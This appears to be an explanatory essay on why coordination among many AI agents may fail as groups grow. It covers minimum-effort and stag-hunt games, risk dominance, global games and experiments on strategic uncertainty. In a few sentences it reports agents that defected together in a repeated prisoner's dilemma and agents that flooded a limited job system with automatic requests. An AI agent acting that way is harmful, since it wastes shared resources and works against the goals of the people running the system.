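# Why coordination among many AI agents may fail as the group grows

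## What a coordination failure is

Game theory studies situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. In one family of these situations, called coordination games, a group can end up with a safe but worse outcome even though everyone would gain if everyone took a certain risk and nobody has a reason to cheat. Economists call this a coordination failure, and it seems to depend heavily on how many people are involved.

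David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project fails without him, but that a thousand people could hardly manage it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes the passage as an early remark on group size in this kind of game. The best-known laboratory evidence comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Pairs of people who stayed together mostly reached the outcome that was best for both, while groups of 14 to 16 moved towards the worst one, even though the payoffs were the same.

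The puzzle has recently become relevant to AI agents because developers now run them in large groups. An agent here is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal set by a user or developer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that each built a computer game. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, reported that OpenAI used thousands of agents to work on whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) put the number at 10,000 agents, working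 for 88 hours.

Martin's thousand agents finished their proof, so size alone does not put such a team in the position of the fifteen people in the laboratory. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether the agents are in a game at all and, if so, what kind. Answering that requires some definitions.

### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of choices. The payoff can be money or any other measure of how well the player does.

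An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In *Strategic Thinking*, Crawford (2024) defines it as a set of decisions in which each player's decision gives that player the highest expected payoff, given the decisions of the others. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody, and all the players might gladly leave it together, even though none would gain by leaving alone.

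A coordination game has several equilibria, and each player does best by matching or fitting what the others choose. An equilibrium that gives every player more than any other does is called payoff-dominant. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points out that games with such an equilibrium lack the usual incentive problem. Because the best outcome is itself an equilibrium, a group that reached it would stay there without contracts or policing, so the difficulty is in reaching it.

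### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck and colleagues used a game in which each player picks an effort level, a whole number from 1 to 7, without talking to the others. Players pay for their own effort, and the lowest effort in the group sets the reward for everyone. In dollars:

payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

This is the minimum-effort game, also called the weakest-link game. Crawford's 1991 paper describes it as a model of team production: members share the output equally, and the member who does least is a bottleneck that wastes the extra work of the rest. A joint report that cannot go out until the last chapter arrives has roughly this structure. The formula gives these payoffs (the empty cells are impossible, since nobody's effort can be below the group's lowest):

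| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | Lowest is 2 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 6 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

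Suppose everyone chooses the same effort, *k*. Each player then earns 0.60 + 0.10*k*. A player who raises their effort by one step pays another 0.10 and gains nothing, because the lowest effort is still *k*. A player who lowers it by one step saves 0.10 but loses 0.20 because the group's lowest effort also falls, for a net loss of 0.10. Larger changes in either direction lose proportionally more. So for every *k* from 1 to 7, no player gains by changing alone.

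That makes seven equilibria, one for each cell on the table's diagonal. They are worth 0.70, 0.80 and so on up to 1.30 per player. Unequal efforts are never an equilibrium (leaving aside players who choose at random), since anyone above the lowest effort could save money by lowering their own to match it.

Whatever the size of the group, every player does best when everyone chooses effort 7. But choosing 7 is risky. If fourteen people in a group of fifteen choose 7 and one chooses 1, the fourteen earn 0.10 each. The one who chose 1 earns 0.70, which is also less than the 1.30 each player would have earned if everyone had chosen 7. The advantage of choosing 1 is that it pays 0.70 whatever anyone else does.

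The formula does not include the number of players. A player who knew that everyone else would choose 7 should also choose 7, whether the group has two members or a thousand. If group size changes behaviour, it presumably does so by changing what players expect of each other. Players can be unsure what others will choose even when everyone fully knows the rules and payoffs. This is called strategic uncertainty.

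### The stag hunt

The same tension appears in a simpler and older form. Rousseau, in the *Discourse on Inequality*, imagined a group hunting a deer. Success needs every hunter to stay at his post, but a hare runs past one of them, and he goes after it. Skyrms turns the story into a game by giving a hunter 4 for a share of the stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Raise the prize for the stag to 10 and the payoffs are:

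- 10 to each hunter if all of them hunt stag
- 3 to a hunter who goes for a hare, whatever the others do
- 0 to a hunter who goes for the stag while anyone else goes for a hare

The game has two equilibria. When all hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 10 to 3. When all hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. If some hunt stag and others hunt hare, the outcome is unstable, because even one hare hunter leaves every stag hunter with nothing, and each stag hunter would do better by switching to hare. The stag's larger payoff does not change which outcomes are equilibria, but it does affect which one is risk dominant, meaning the better bet for a hunter who is very unsure what the others will do.

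The two games are close relatives. Crawford gets a stag hunt out of the minimum-effort game by allowing only two effort levels. What the longer game adds is gradation: a group can slide from 7 to 5 to 3, and an observer can watch it happen. (In some versions of the stag hunt it is enough that *most* hunters stay at their posts. In the version above it takes all of them, which is the harshest requirement.)

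### Two meanings of "failure"

*When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of the laboratory evidence, distinguishes two uses of "coordination failure" in the literature. The phrase can mean that players fail to reach any equilibrium, or that they fail to coordinate on the payoff-dominant one, which is how van Huyck and colleagues used it.

From here on, a coordination failure is a group settling on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one. Failing to reach any equilibrium is miscoordination. Three players who choose efforts 7, 4 and 2 have miscoordinated, and at least two of them will wish they had chosen differently. Three players who all choose 1, round after round, are in a coordination failure. In another sense they coordinate perfectly, and the state lasts because each predicts the others correctly and responds with the best available choice. By this definition,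 a group whose members all choose 4 has also failed, but less badly, since each gets 1.00 when 1.30 was possible.

Researchers disagree about how often coordination failure happens. Devetag and Ortmann quote the economist Colin Camerer's verdict that it is common, but conclude that it is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because their survey shows that the result depends on conditions an experimenter can set: how attractive the safe choice is, how much players lose from a mismatch, how many people play, and what they learn between rounds.

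### Other ways for a group to do badly

Groups do badly for many reasons other than their members' doubts about each other. Four of these reasons are easy to confuse with coordination failure, and large teams of AI agents can have all four problems.

**Social dilemmas.** In a social dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs Skyrms uses, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, but if only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting is therefore better against both a cooperator (4 rather than 3) and a defector (2 rather than 1). Trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still does better by defecting. In the stag hunt, the same certainty makes hunting stag the better choice.

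Repetition can turn a social dilemma into a coordination problem, however. Skyrms gives an example in which the prisoner's dilemma repeats, with a 0.6 chance of another round each time, and the players choose between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each over the whole run. Someone who always defects expects 7 against a conditional cooperator and 5 against another defector, while a conditional cooperator who meets a defector expects 4. These payoffs make the repeated game a stag hunt. Anthropic reports that its agents, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which cut their rewards. Whether that was a social dilemma or a coordination failure depends on the payoffs and on how likely another round was.

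**Conventions.** A convention is a shared choice among equally good options, where only matching matters. For example, drivers who meet head-on need to keep to the same side of the road, but left works as well as right. The group can still miscoordinate, and drivers may collide, but it can't get stuck on a worse equilibrium because the equilibria are equally good.

**Congestion.** Sometimes matching is harmful. Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment do well only if one goes and the other stops. Anthropic gives a machine example in which agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. (If each agent gained by asking more often however often the others asked, the queue was a social dilemma as well. Real cases are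 often mixtures.)

**The overhead of dividing work.** More workers need more bookkeeping, even if each is certain that all the others are doing their best. Two projects had trouble with this, though no agent in either held back for fear that the others would. In one project at Anthropic, many agents working on the same code claimed tasks by writing small text files, so that no two would do the same job, but they still often had to reconcile conflicting changes. Martin reports that early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because agents lost track of the state of the project.

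### Why the diagnosis matters

Suppose a developer could send every agent in a group a fully believable message that all the others are about to choose option A. In a stag hunt where A is hunting the stag, this assurance is all the group lacked, so each agent's best choice is now A, even with the same payoffs. The message also works for a convention, where any option would do as long as every agent hears the same one.

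In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the message changes nothing because defecting still gives each player a better payoff. The remedy has to change the payoffs, through penalties, binding agreements or the prospect of future dealings. At the crossing or in the job queue, telling everyone that everyone is going doesn't help. The players need a way to act differently from one another. Crawford's example is the traffic light, which lets otherwise identical drivers act on different colours. Reassurance about colleagues doesn't help agents that have lost track of a project either. For this, Martin's team of a thousand had a shared database in which the agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

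## Risk dominance: when the safe choice wins over the better one

A hunter who can't be sure what the others will do still has to choose, and knowing the equilibria isn't enough to decide, because all-stag and all-hare are both equilibria. Game theorists call the search for a rule that singles out one equilibrium "equilibrium selection". The most useful rule here is risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out in 1988.

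### Two players

A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the amount its payoff falls if it leaves that equilibrium while the other player stays. Of the two equilibria, the risk-dominant one has the larger product of the two players' deviation losses.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) uses a stag hunt in which each player earns 1,000 if both make the risky choice, but a player who makes it alone gets 0. The safe choice gives a player 800 whatever the other does. A player who switches alone therefore loses 200 by leaving the risky equilibrium and 800 by leaving the safe one. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 200 × 200 = 40,000 for the risky equilibrium and 800 × 800 = 640,000 for the safe one, so the safe equilibrium is risk dominant even though both players earn less in it.

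If the other player takes the risk with probability *p*, the risky choice yields 1,000*p* on average, which beats the safe choice's 800 only when *p* is above 0.8. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher average payoff when *p* is one half. Here that is again the safe choice, which yields 800 while the risky one averages 500. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, hunting stag averages 5 at even odds and hunting hare yields 3, so for two hunters the better equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one.

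A cruder rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Devetag and Ortmann find this unattractive because it always favours the safe option, however little that option pays. Risk dominance takes the stakes into account. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) give the example of a bet that wins you $10,000 if a certain other person accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if that person declines. They believe many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first. By the arithmetic above, you should accept only if you are more than 90% sure that the other person will too.

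When two players play van Huyck and colleagues' minimum-effort game, risk dominance favours neither high nor low effort. A player who drops from effort level 7 to 1 while the other stays at 7 sees their payoff fall from 1.30 to 0.70, a loss of 0.60. A player who rises from 1 to 7 while the other stays at 1 also loses 0.60, as their payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.10. The losses are equal for any other two effort levels as well.

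### Many players: the potential function

*An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) reports that there is no consensus on how to extend risk dominance to games with more players or more choices. One candidate uses a potential function, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed in general form in 1996. A potential function assigns a number to each combination of players' choices. When one player changes their choice, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Many games have no such function, but the minimum-effort game does.

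Suppose each player earns *a* × (lowest effort) − *b* × (own effort). The potential is then

V = *a* × (lowest effort) − *b* × (sum of all efforts)

The reward appears once and the costs appear *n* times, where *n* is the number of players. A player who changes their own effort alters the lowest effort, perhaps, and one term of the sum. Both changes match the changes in that player's payoff, as the definition requires. If everyone chooses the same effort *e*, the potential is

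V = (*a* − *nb*) × *e*

The potential is highest at the highest effort when *n* is below *a*/*b*, because the bracket is positive, and at the lowest effort when *n* is above *a*/*b*. Van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs have *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.10, so the threshold is 2, and a group of two is again tied. With three players the potential is −0.10*e*, and with fifteen it is −1.30*e*.

Having the players move one at a time makes it clearer why costs are counted *n* times. If fifteen players at effort 1 move up to effort 2 in turn, the first fourteen each lose 0.10, because the lowest effort is still 1. Only the last one gains, by 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so the total is −1.30. If they then return to effort 1 in turn, the first player to drop loses 0.10 and each of the other fourteen gains 0.10, for a total of +1.30. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) describes this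 sum as the players' overall incentive to move from one outcome to another. In a big group, almost everyone has to move up at a loss before the last player gains.

For high effort to maximise the potential in a group of fifteen, each step of effort would have to cost less than 1.34 cents instead of 10. For a thousand players, the limit is a fiftieth of a cent. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran their large groups with free effort, which is below the threshold for any group size, and by the end nearly everyone chose 7. As Goeree and Holt observe, this comparison uses rather extreme values on either side of the threshold, so it supports the direction of the prediction much better than the threshold's exact location.

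It isn't obvious why players should end up where the potential is highest, since none of them is trying to maximise it. Monderer and Shapley wrote only that the potential "technically" defines a way of selecting equilibria. In *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, Ui considers what could justify this method.

Milchtaich compares two stag hunts in which the safe choice always pays 0. In the first, two players who take the risk get 3 each, and a lone risk-taker loses 1. In the second, two risk-takers get 1 each, and a lone one loses 3. The games have the same potential apart from the labels on the choices, but it is highest at the better equilibrium in the first game and at the safe one in the second. The potential depends only on what players gain or lose by switching, not on how well off they are together.

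### Global games

A different argument uses global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme introduced these games in *Global games and equilibrium selection* (1993), where their argument covered two players with two choices each. They extended it to groups in their paper on stag hunts.

Suppose that in the stag hunt that pays 10 for a stag, the hunters don't know exactly how many hares are in the forest, so they are slightly unsure what hunting hare is worth. Each looks around and makes an estimate that is right on average.

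1. A hunter who estimates that hare is worth more than 10 hunts hare, whatever the others do.
2. A hunter whose estimate is just under 10 expects that somebody else's estimate is probably over 10. That person will hunt hare and ruin the stag hunt, so this hunter goes for hare too.
3. Hunters with slightly lower estimates now have the same worry about hunters just above them, and the argument keeps spreading downwards.
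4. A similar argument spreads upwards from the other end. A hunter who thinks hares are worth less than nothing hunts stag regardless, which reassures hunters whose estimates are just above zero.

The two chains of reasoning meet at a cutoff. Hunters with estimates above it hunt hare, and those with estimates below it hunt stag. To find the cutoff, consider a hunter whose estimate is exactly at it. Each of the others will hunt stag if their estimate is lower. The hunter has no idea how their own estimate ranks in the group, so each of the *n* possible ranks is equally likely. The number of others hunting stag is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *n* − 1.

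If the hunt needs everyone, only one of these *n* cases succeeds. Hunting stag is worth 10/*n* on average, and this is the cutoff. When a hare is worth 3, the comparison is:

- two hunters: 5 against 3, so stag
- three hunters: 3.33 against 3, so stag
- four hunters: 2.50 against 3, so hare
- fifteen hunters: 0.67 against 3, so hare

The potential function gives the same answer. If *n* hunters switch one by one from hare to stag, each except the last loses 3 and the last gains 7, so the changes add up to 10 − 3*n*. This total is positive for three hunters and negative for four.

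*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) shows that hunters can reach the same choice without going through this long chain of reasoning. A player can estimate the payoffs, treat every possible share of risk-takers among the others as equally likely, and choose whatever does best. Morris and Shin call this belief "Laplacian", after the mathematician who recommended equal odds for unknown events. The choice is the same even when the belief is quite wrong. For example, when the errors in the estimates are tiny and the payoff from hare is clearly above or below the cutoff, each player can be almost certain what the others will do.

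The size of the errors doesn't affect the cutoff. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, Morris and Shin (2002) let private differences in cost shrink towards zero, so that in the limit everyone knows everyone's cost. A player at the cutoff still regards every share of contributors as equally likely. They call this "reverberant doubt", Douglas Hofstadter's phrase for a small doubt that grows as players think about each other's doubts. The outcome can also be wasteful. Four hunters would all gain from hunting stag whenever a hare is worth less than 10, but in the global game they do so only when a hare is worth less than 2.50.

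### When the group doesn't need everyone

The 10/*n* rule assumes that one hunter can ruin the hunt. Large groups are much less of a problem if the hunt needs only a certain share of the members. Suppose that 600 hunters out of 1,000 are enough. If every number of other stag hunters is equally likely, a stag hunter's chance of success is 401 in 1,000, so hunting stag is worth 4.01, compared with 3 for a hare. If all 1,000 had to take part, hunting stag would be worth 0.01. The risk depends on how many members can drop out before the task fails, and adding members is harmful here mainly when each new one can spoil the result.

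Coordination can still fail when success requires less than 100% participation, if the loss from failure is large enough. Morris and Shin take an example from the economist Lawrence Summers. Each lender has put $10 into a borrower, who survives as long as no more than a third of the lenders withdraw. A lender who stays earns $1 if the borrower remains solvent and loses the $10 if not, while a lender who withdraws breaks even. If every share of lenders staying is equally likely, the borrower survives one time in three, and staying loses $6.33 on average. Morris and Shin therefore calculate that everyone withdraws, although Summers thought the good equilibrium, in which everyone stays, looked fairly robust.

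### Shared doubt and separate temptations

The global-games result holds only if the players are unsure about something they have in common, such as the number of hares in the forest. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters whose temptations are unrelated. Everyone knows that an ordinary hare is worth 3, say, but each hunter has a separate 1% chance of finding a hare worth more than the stag. A hunter who finds an ordinary hare can expect the stag hunt to succeed with probability 0.99^(*n* − 1). Hunting stag is still worthwhile if this probability is at least 0.3, which it is for groups of up to 120.

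All-hare is also an equilibrium of this game, so the calculation shows only that hunting stag remains possible. Still, 120 is far more than three. Morris and Shin likewise find that fully independent differences in cost bring back more than one equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson don't think anyone can say in the abstract which kind of doubt to assume. It depends on whether the players share a source of uncertainty or have separate reasons to drop out.

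In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023), players who don't know how reliable their information is move towards the option with a constant payoff, such as hare. Players who know their information is poor instead move towards whichever option does best when every number of risk-takers is equally likely. In a small group, that option can be stag.

### Noisy choice: the logit equilibrium

So far the players have made no mistakes. In *Minimum-effort coordination games*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001) allow for mistakes by making players more likely, but not certain, to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(expected payoff/μ), where a higher μ means noisier choices. At μ = 0.40, with payoffs in dollars, a player who expects 40 cents more from one of two options picks it about 73% of the time. In a logit equilibrium,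 players who respond to each other's choice probabilities in this way end up choosing with those same probabilities.

To see how this works with van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, let players choose only effort 1 or effort 7, with μ = 0.40. If each other player chooses 7 with probability *q*, all of them do so with probability *q* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. Choosing 7 instead of 1 costs 0.60 for certain and brings in an extra 1.20 only if all the others choose 7 too. Solving for the *q* that reproduces itself gives:

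| Players | Cost per step of effort | Players choosing 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.05 | 86% |
| 2 | $0.10 | 50% |
| 2 | $0.15 | 14% |
| 3 | $0.10 | 20% |
| 15 | $0.10 | 18% |

Without noise, everyone choosing 1 and everyone choosing 7 are equilibria in all five rows. Nash equilibrium therefore gives no reason to expect the rows to differ. With noise, high effort becomes less common as its cost rises and as players join. Most of the fall in this example comes with the third player, since by then high effort is already rare and further players have little left to discourage. (In this two-level version, much smaller values of μ can produce several logit equilibria.)

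When players can choose any effort in a continuous range, Anderson and colleagues prove that there is only one logit equilibrium. It maximises what they call stochastic potential, which is the expected potential plus μ times a term that rewards a wider spread of choices. As the noise vanishes, that term stops mattering and the players approach the outcome with the highest ordinary potential. This again gives the threshold *a*/*b*, and some reason to take it seriously, because players who only respond to their own payoffs, with occasional errors, end up at the outcome it predicts.

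### Do the definitions agree?

The global-games cutoff and three other rules give the same answer for two players, but van Damme and Carlsson find that all four generally give different answers for more than two.

Harsanyi and Selten's own procedure starts with an outside observer forecasting what each hunter will do. The observer assumes that each hunter expects the others either all to hunt stag or all to hunt hare, and that the probability the hunter gives to all-stag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With payoffs of 10 and 3, a hunter hunts stag if that probability is above 0.3, so the observer forecasts that each hunter will choose stag with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The hunters adopt this forecast as their starting belief and respond to it. In a stag hunt they all respond in the same way, and that response is the outcome.

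Werner Güth proposed comparing the products of deviation losses, as in the two-player case, which amounts to treating everyone else as a single opponent. Güth and Bernd Kalkofen proposed a rule they called resistance, which amounts to choosing what is best for a hunter if each of the others decides by tossing a fair coin. The table applies all four rules to a hunt that needs everyone. The hare is worth 3 in both columns, and the stag is worth 10 in the middle column.

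| Rule | Smallest group that hunts hare | Stag prize that 15 hunters would need |
|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses | none, at any size | more than 6 |
| Resistance | 3 | more than 49,152 |
| Global games | 4 | more than 45 |
| Harsanyi and Selten | 5 | more than about 22.4 |

Van Damme and Carlsson trace the differences to what each rule assumes about how closely the other players' beliefs or choices are correlated. If the others all make the same choice, adding players changes nothing. If each independently has a one-half chance of cooperating, every new player halves the chance of success. Güth himself admitted that ignoring group size might be a major deficiency of the product rule. Under the other three rules, a hunt that needs everyone becomes a bad bet in a large enough group, but the rules differ enormously in how large a prize would make it worthwhile. An exact threshold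 such as "four hunters" is therefore only as reliable as the rule's assumption about players' beliefs.

### The case for payoff dominance

Some theorists think players should choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Van Damme and Carlsson give the argument, which draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium, and since they all know this, they don't need to talk. Despite their work on risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above it in 1988, though they knew the justification was questionable. Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995.

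Van Damme and Carlsson reply that the argument comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person. Each hunter has to decide alone, and "we would all agree on stag" is a reason to hunt stag only if the others will act on it too. This objection seems fair, and it gets stronger as more people have to act on the same thought. But it doesn't show that payoff dominance is wrong about a group whose members do expect each other to pick the best equilibrium.

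### From a criterion to a path

Suppose that fifteen players have all just chosen effort 7. The potential is highest at effort 1, but a player who expects the others to repeat their choices should choose 7 again. The definition of the potential doesn't explain why effort would start to fall. Likewise, payoff dominance doesn't explain how fifteen players stuck at 1 would reach a higher effort. Goeree and Holt make a related point about theories in which players copy each other or respond to the last round's efforts. These theories make the same predictions at any effort cost, as long as an extra step of effort costs less than it can bring in. They therefore leave out the effect of effort cost, which risk dominance takes into account.

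Mistakes are one possible path to the safe choice. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (2004), Anderson, Goeree and Holt let players keep adjusting their choices toward higher payoffs, with random errors. They show that in every game with a potential function, this process is stable and its resting point is a logit equilibrium. In the group of fifteen, someone drops to 5 by mistake, the others find that their extra effort was wasted, and the players continue adjusting from there.

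Other ways of learning can lead to different outcomes. In *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt*, Golman and Page compare cultural learning with individual learning, in which each player forms beliefs about the others and responds to those beliefs. In the family of stag hunts they study, cultural learners settle on cooperation more often.

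## Strategic uncertainty: how doubt about others grows with the group

A group that has reached effort 7 can fall to a lower effort because its members are never quite sure what the others will do next. This doubt is called strategic uncertainty, and it is easy to confuse with three other things.

Strategic uncertainty differs from ordinary risk, ignorance of the payoffs and distrust of other people's motives. A gambler who bets on a die knows the odds. A hunter doesn't know the odds that another hunter will stay at his post, and that hunter's choice depends partly on what he expects the first one to do. Hunters may also be ignorant of the payoffs if they can't tell how many hares are in the forest, but even a complete count wouldn't tell them where the other hunters will be. Strategic uncertainty can also exist without distrust. In the minimum-effort game, nobody profits from another player's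 loss, but a player who believes that everyone in the group is well-meaning can still choose 1 for fear that one of them will be cautious.

### How sure a player has to be

Suppose the players in van Huyck and colleagues' game choose only between efforts 1 and 7. Effort 1 pays 0.70 for certain. Effort 7 pays 1.30 if all the others choose it too, and 0.10 otherwise. If *P* is the probability that all the others choose 7, effort 7 pays 0.10 + 1.20*P* on average, which is more than 0.70 when *P* is above one half.

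In a group of any size, effort 7 is at least as good a bet as effort 1 exactly when the probability that all the other players choose 7 is at least one half. If each of the *n* − 1 others chooses 7 with probability *p*, independently of the rest, that probability is *p*^(*n* − 1).

| Players | *p* needed for effort 7 | Chance that all the others choose 7 if *p* is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 95% |
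| 3 | 0.71 | 90% |
| 15 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | practically zero |

In a pair, a player can reasonably choose effort 7 even if they think the other is only 50% likely to do the same. In a group of a thousand, they have to believe that each of the others is 99.93% likely to choose 7. In any group of fifteen or more, effort 7 is a good bet only if the player expects fewer than about 0.7 low choices from all the others combined, so the acceptable number of lapses doesn't grow with the group.

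This comes from the rule that the lowest effort decides the group's outcome. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* (Al-Ubaydli, 2009) describes two stag hunts with the same payoffs but different rules for success. The safe choice pays 3, and the risky one pays 5 if the group succeeds and 1 if it fails, so a player again needs at least even odds of success to justify the risk. In the weakest-link version, the group succeeds only if everyone takes the risk. In the other version, the median choice decides the outcome, so a majority is enough.

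If each of the other players takes the risk with probability *p* = 0.6, a risk-taker in a weakest-link group of fifteen succeeds less than once in a thousand tries. Under the median rule, a few cautious members can't make the risk fail, so the same player succeeds 85% of the time. In a group of 101 the figure rises to 98%, because the share of risk-takers in a larger group tends to be closer to 60%. The risk becomes worthwhile when *p* reaches about 0.47 for fifteen players and 0.495 for 101, and this threshold never goes above one half.

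A large group can still fail under the median rule. If *p* is 0.4, a majority will almost certainly play safe, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. But coordinating a large group no longer requires near-perfect confidence in every member.

### When the others' choices are linked

The table holds only if the others choose independently, and often they don't. People who share a habit or have heard the same news may all make the same choice, and if they always do, the size of the group makes no difference.

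A partial link already makes a big difference. Imagine a thousand players with a 60% chance of all following the same cue, which points to effort 7 nine times in ten. Otherwise they decide separately, and each chooses 7 with probability 0.9. The separate decisions are hopeless, since 0.9^999 is practically zero, but the common cue alone gives a 54% chance that everyone else chooses 7. Effort 7 is then the better bet, although *p* is far below the 0.9993 in the table. (Copies of a single AI model might be linked in this way.)

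Links make the group behave more like one player, whose choice the others still have to guess. They don't by themselves lead players to choose high effort, however, because a shared habit of caution would put all thousand players at effort 1.

### Doubts about other people's doubts

So far we have taken a player's belief *p* as given. But the other players are also forming expectations, so a player can be uncertain about the others' doubts.

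Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara play the minimum-effort game, and Ann is certain that Ben and Cara are careful and want to reach 7. If she thinks Ben suspects Cara of carelessness, she should expect Ben to choose 1, so she should choose 1 too, even though she thinks his suspicion is groundless. Ann may also be wrong that Ben is suspicious. If Ben and Cara make similar mistakes about what the others believe, all three choose 1 even though nobody is careless and nobody thinks anyone is. Game theorists call beliefs about other people's beliefs higher-order beliefs.

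The global-games argument uses the same kind of chain but starts it from small errors about the payoffs, whereas Ann's problem can arise when everyone knows the payoffs exactly.

Such doubts have many more ways to arise in a large group. In a pair, the only relevant expectation each player has to wonder about is what the other expects of them. A member of a group of fifteen faces fourteen others, each with expectations about fourteen people, for a total of 196 expectations. In a group of a thousand, the total is 998,001. Hume's two neighbours avoid roughly this problem when each knows the other's mind.

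Nobody works through a million such beliefs. We need data to know whether people reason even one or two steps along these chains, and whether their confidence falls as the group grows.

### Measuring doubt with lotteries

In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) followed Morris and Shin's suggestion that strategic uncertainty could be measured. They measured it in money, using the certainty equivalent, a tool from the study of gambling. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that someone considers as good as a gamble.

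Participants in Frankfurt and Barcelona repeatedly chose between a safe payment, which rose from €1.50 to €15 in ten steps, and an uncertain payment of €15 or nothing. In one block of choices, the uncertain option was a lottery that paid €15 with probability two thirds. In three other blocks, it paid €15 if enough other members of the participant's group also chose it. The groups had 4, 7 or 10 members, and the required share of the other members was one third, two thirds or all. Participants got no feedback until the end, so they couldn't learn from one choice to the next.

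Most people took the uncertain option while the safe payment was low and switched once as it rose. The switching point shows what the uncertain option was worth to them. These are the average highest safe payments that participants in Frankfurt turned down:

| Group size | Lottery | A third of the others needed | Two thirds needed | All needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €7.56 | €9.27 | €6.62 | €4.88 |
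| 7 | €7.46 | €8.61 | €6.17 | €4.37 |
| 10 | €7.55 | €9.36 | €6.54 | €4.01 |

Participants thus treated a game that needed a third of the others to join in as safer than a lottery with a two-in-three chance of winning, and one that needed all of them as much riskier. People who were more cautious in the lottery were also more cautious in the games, so attitudes to risk explain part of their choices. But choices varied more in the games than in the lottery, probably because people also disagreed about what the others would do.

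The differences between group sizes are small, and Heinemann and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of size on individual choices when the required share stayed the same. Choices depended on how many members could drop out without the group failing. A group of four that needed everyone and a group of ten in which each member needed a third of the others both required four people to succeed, but participants valued the first at €4.88 and the second at €9.36.

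The risk of failure grew with the group, even though people were hardly more cautious in larger groups. The researchers used the choices of participants in Frankfurt to calculate how often randomly formed groups would succeed if success required everyone to join and the safe payment was only €1.50. Groups of four would succeed 37% of the time, groups of seven 9% and groups of ten 2%. These figures imply that between two thirds and four fifths of individuals were willing to take the risk at each size. This is the *p*^(*n* − 1) problem with real choices instead of assumed ones. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because the participants couldn't communicate or see each other's choices.

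The researchers estimated how likely each participant thought success was by comparing their choices in the games with their choices in the lottery. When success required all the others to join, 70% of participants were too optimistic and 14% too pessimistic. When it required only a third, 23% were too optimistic and 46% too pessimistic. Participants seemed to guess directly whether the group would succeed. Their choices didn't fit the idea that people estimate what each other member will do and then combine the estimates.

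On this evidence, people start out with about the same confidence whatever the group's size, at least between four and ten members, and a larger group is then more likely to disappoint them. This complicates the simple account in which people play safe in a large group because they calculate that someone will let them down. In a ten-person group that needs every member, the global-games cutoff gives each person a switching point of €1.50. Following the cutoff would have served 78% of participants in Frankfurt better than their own judgement.

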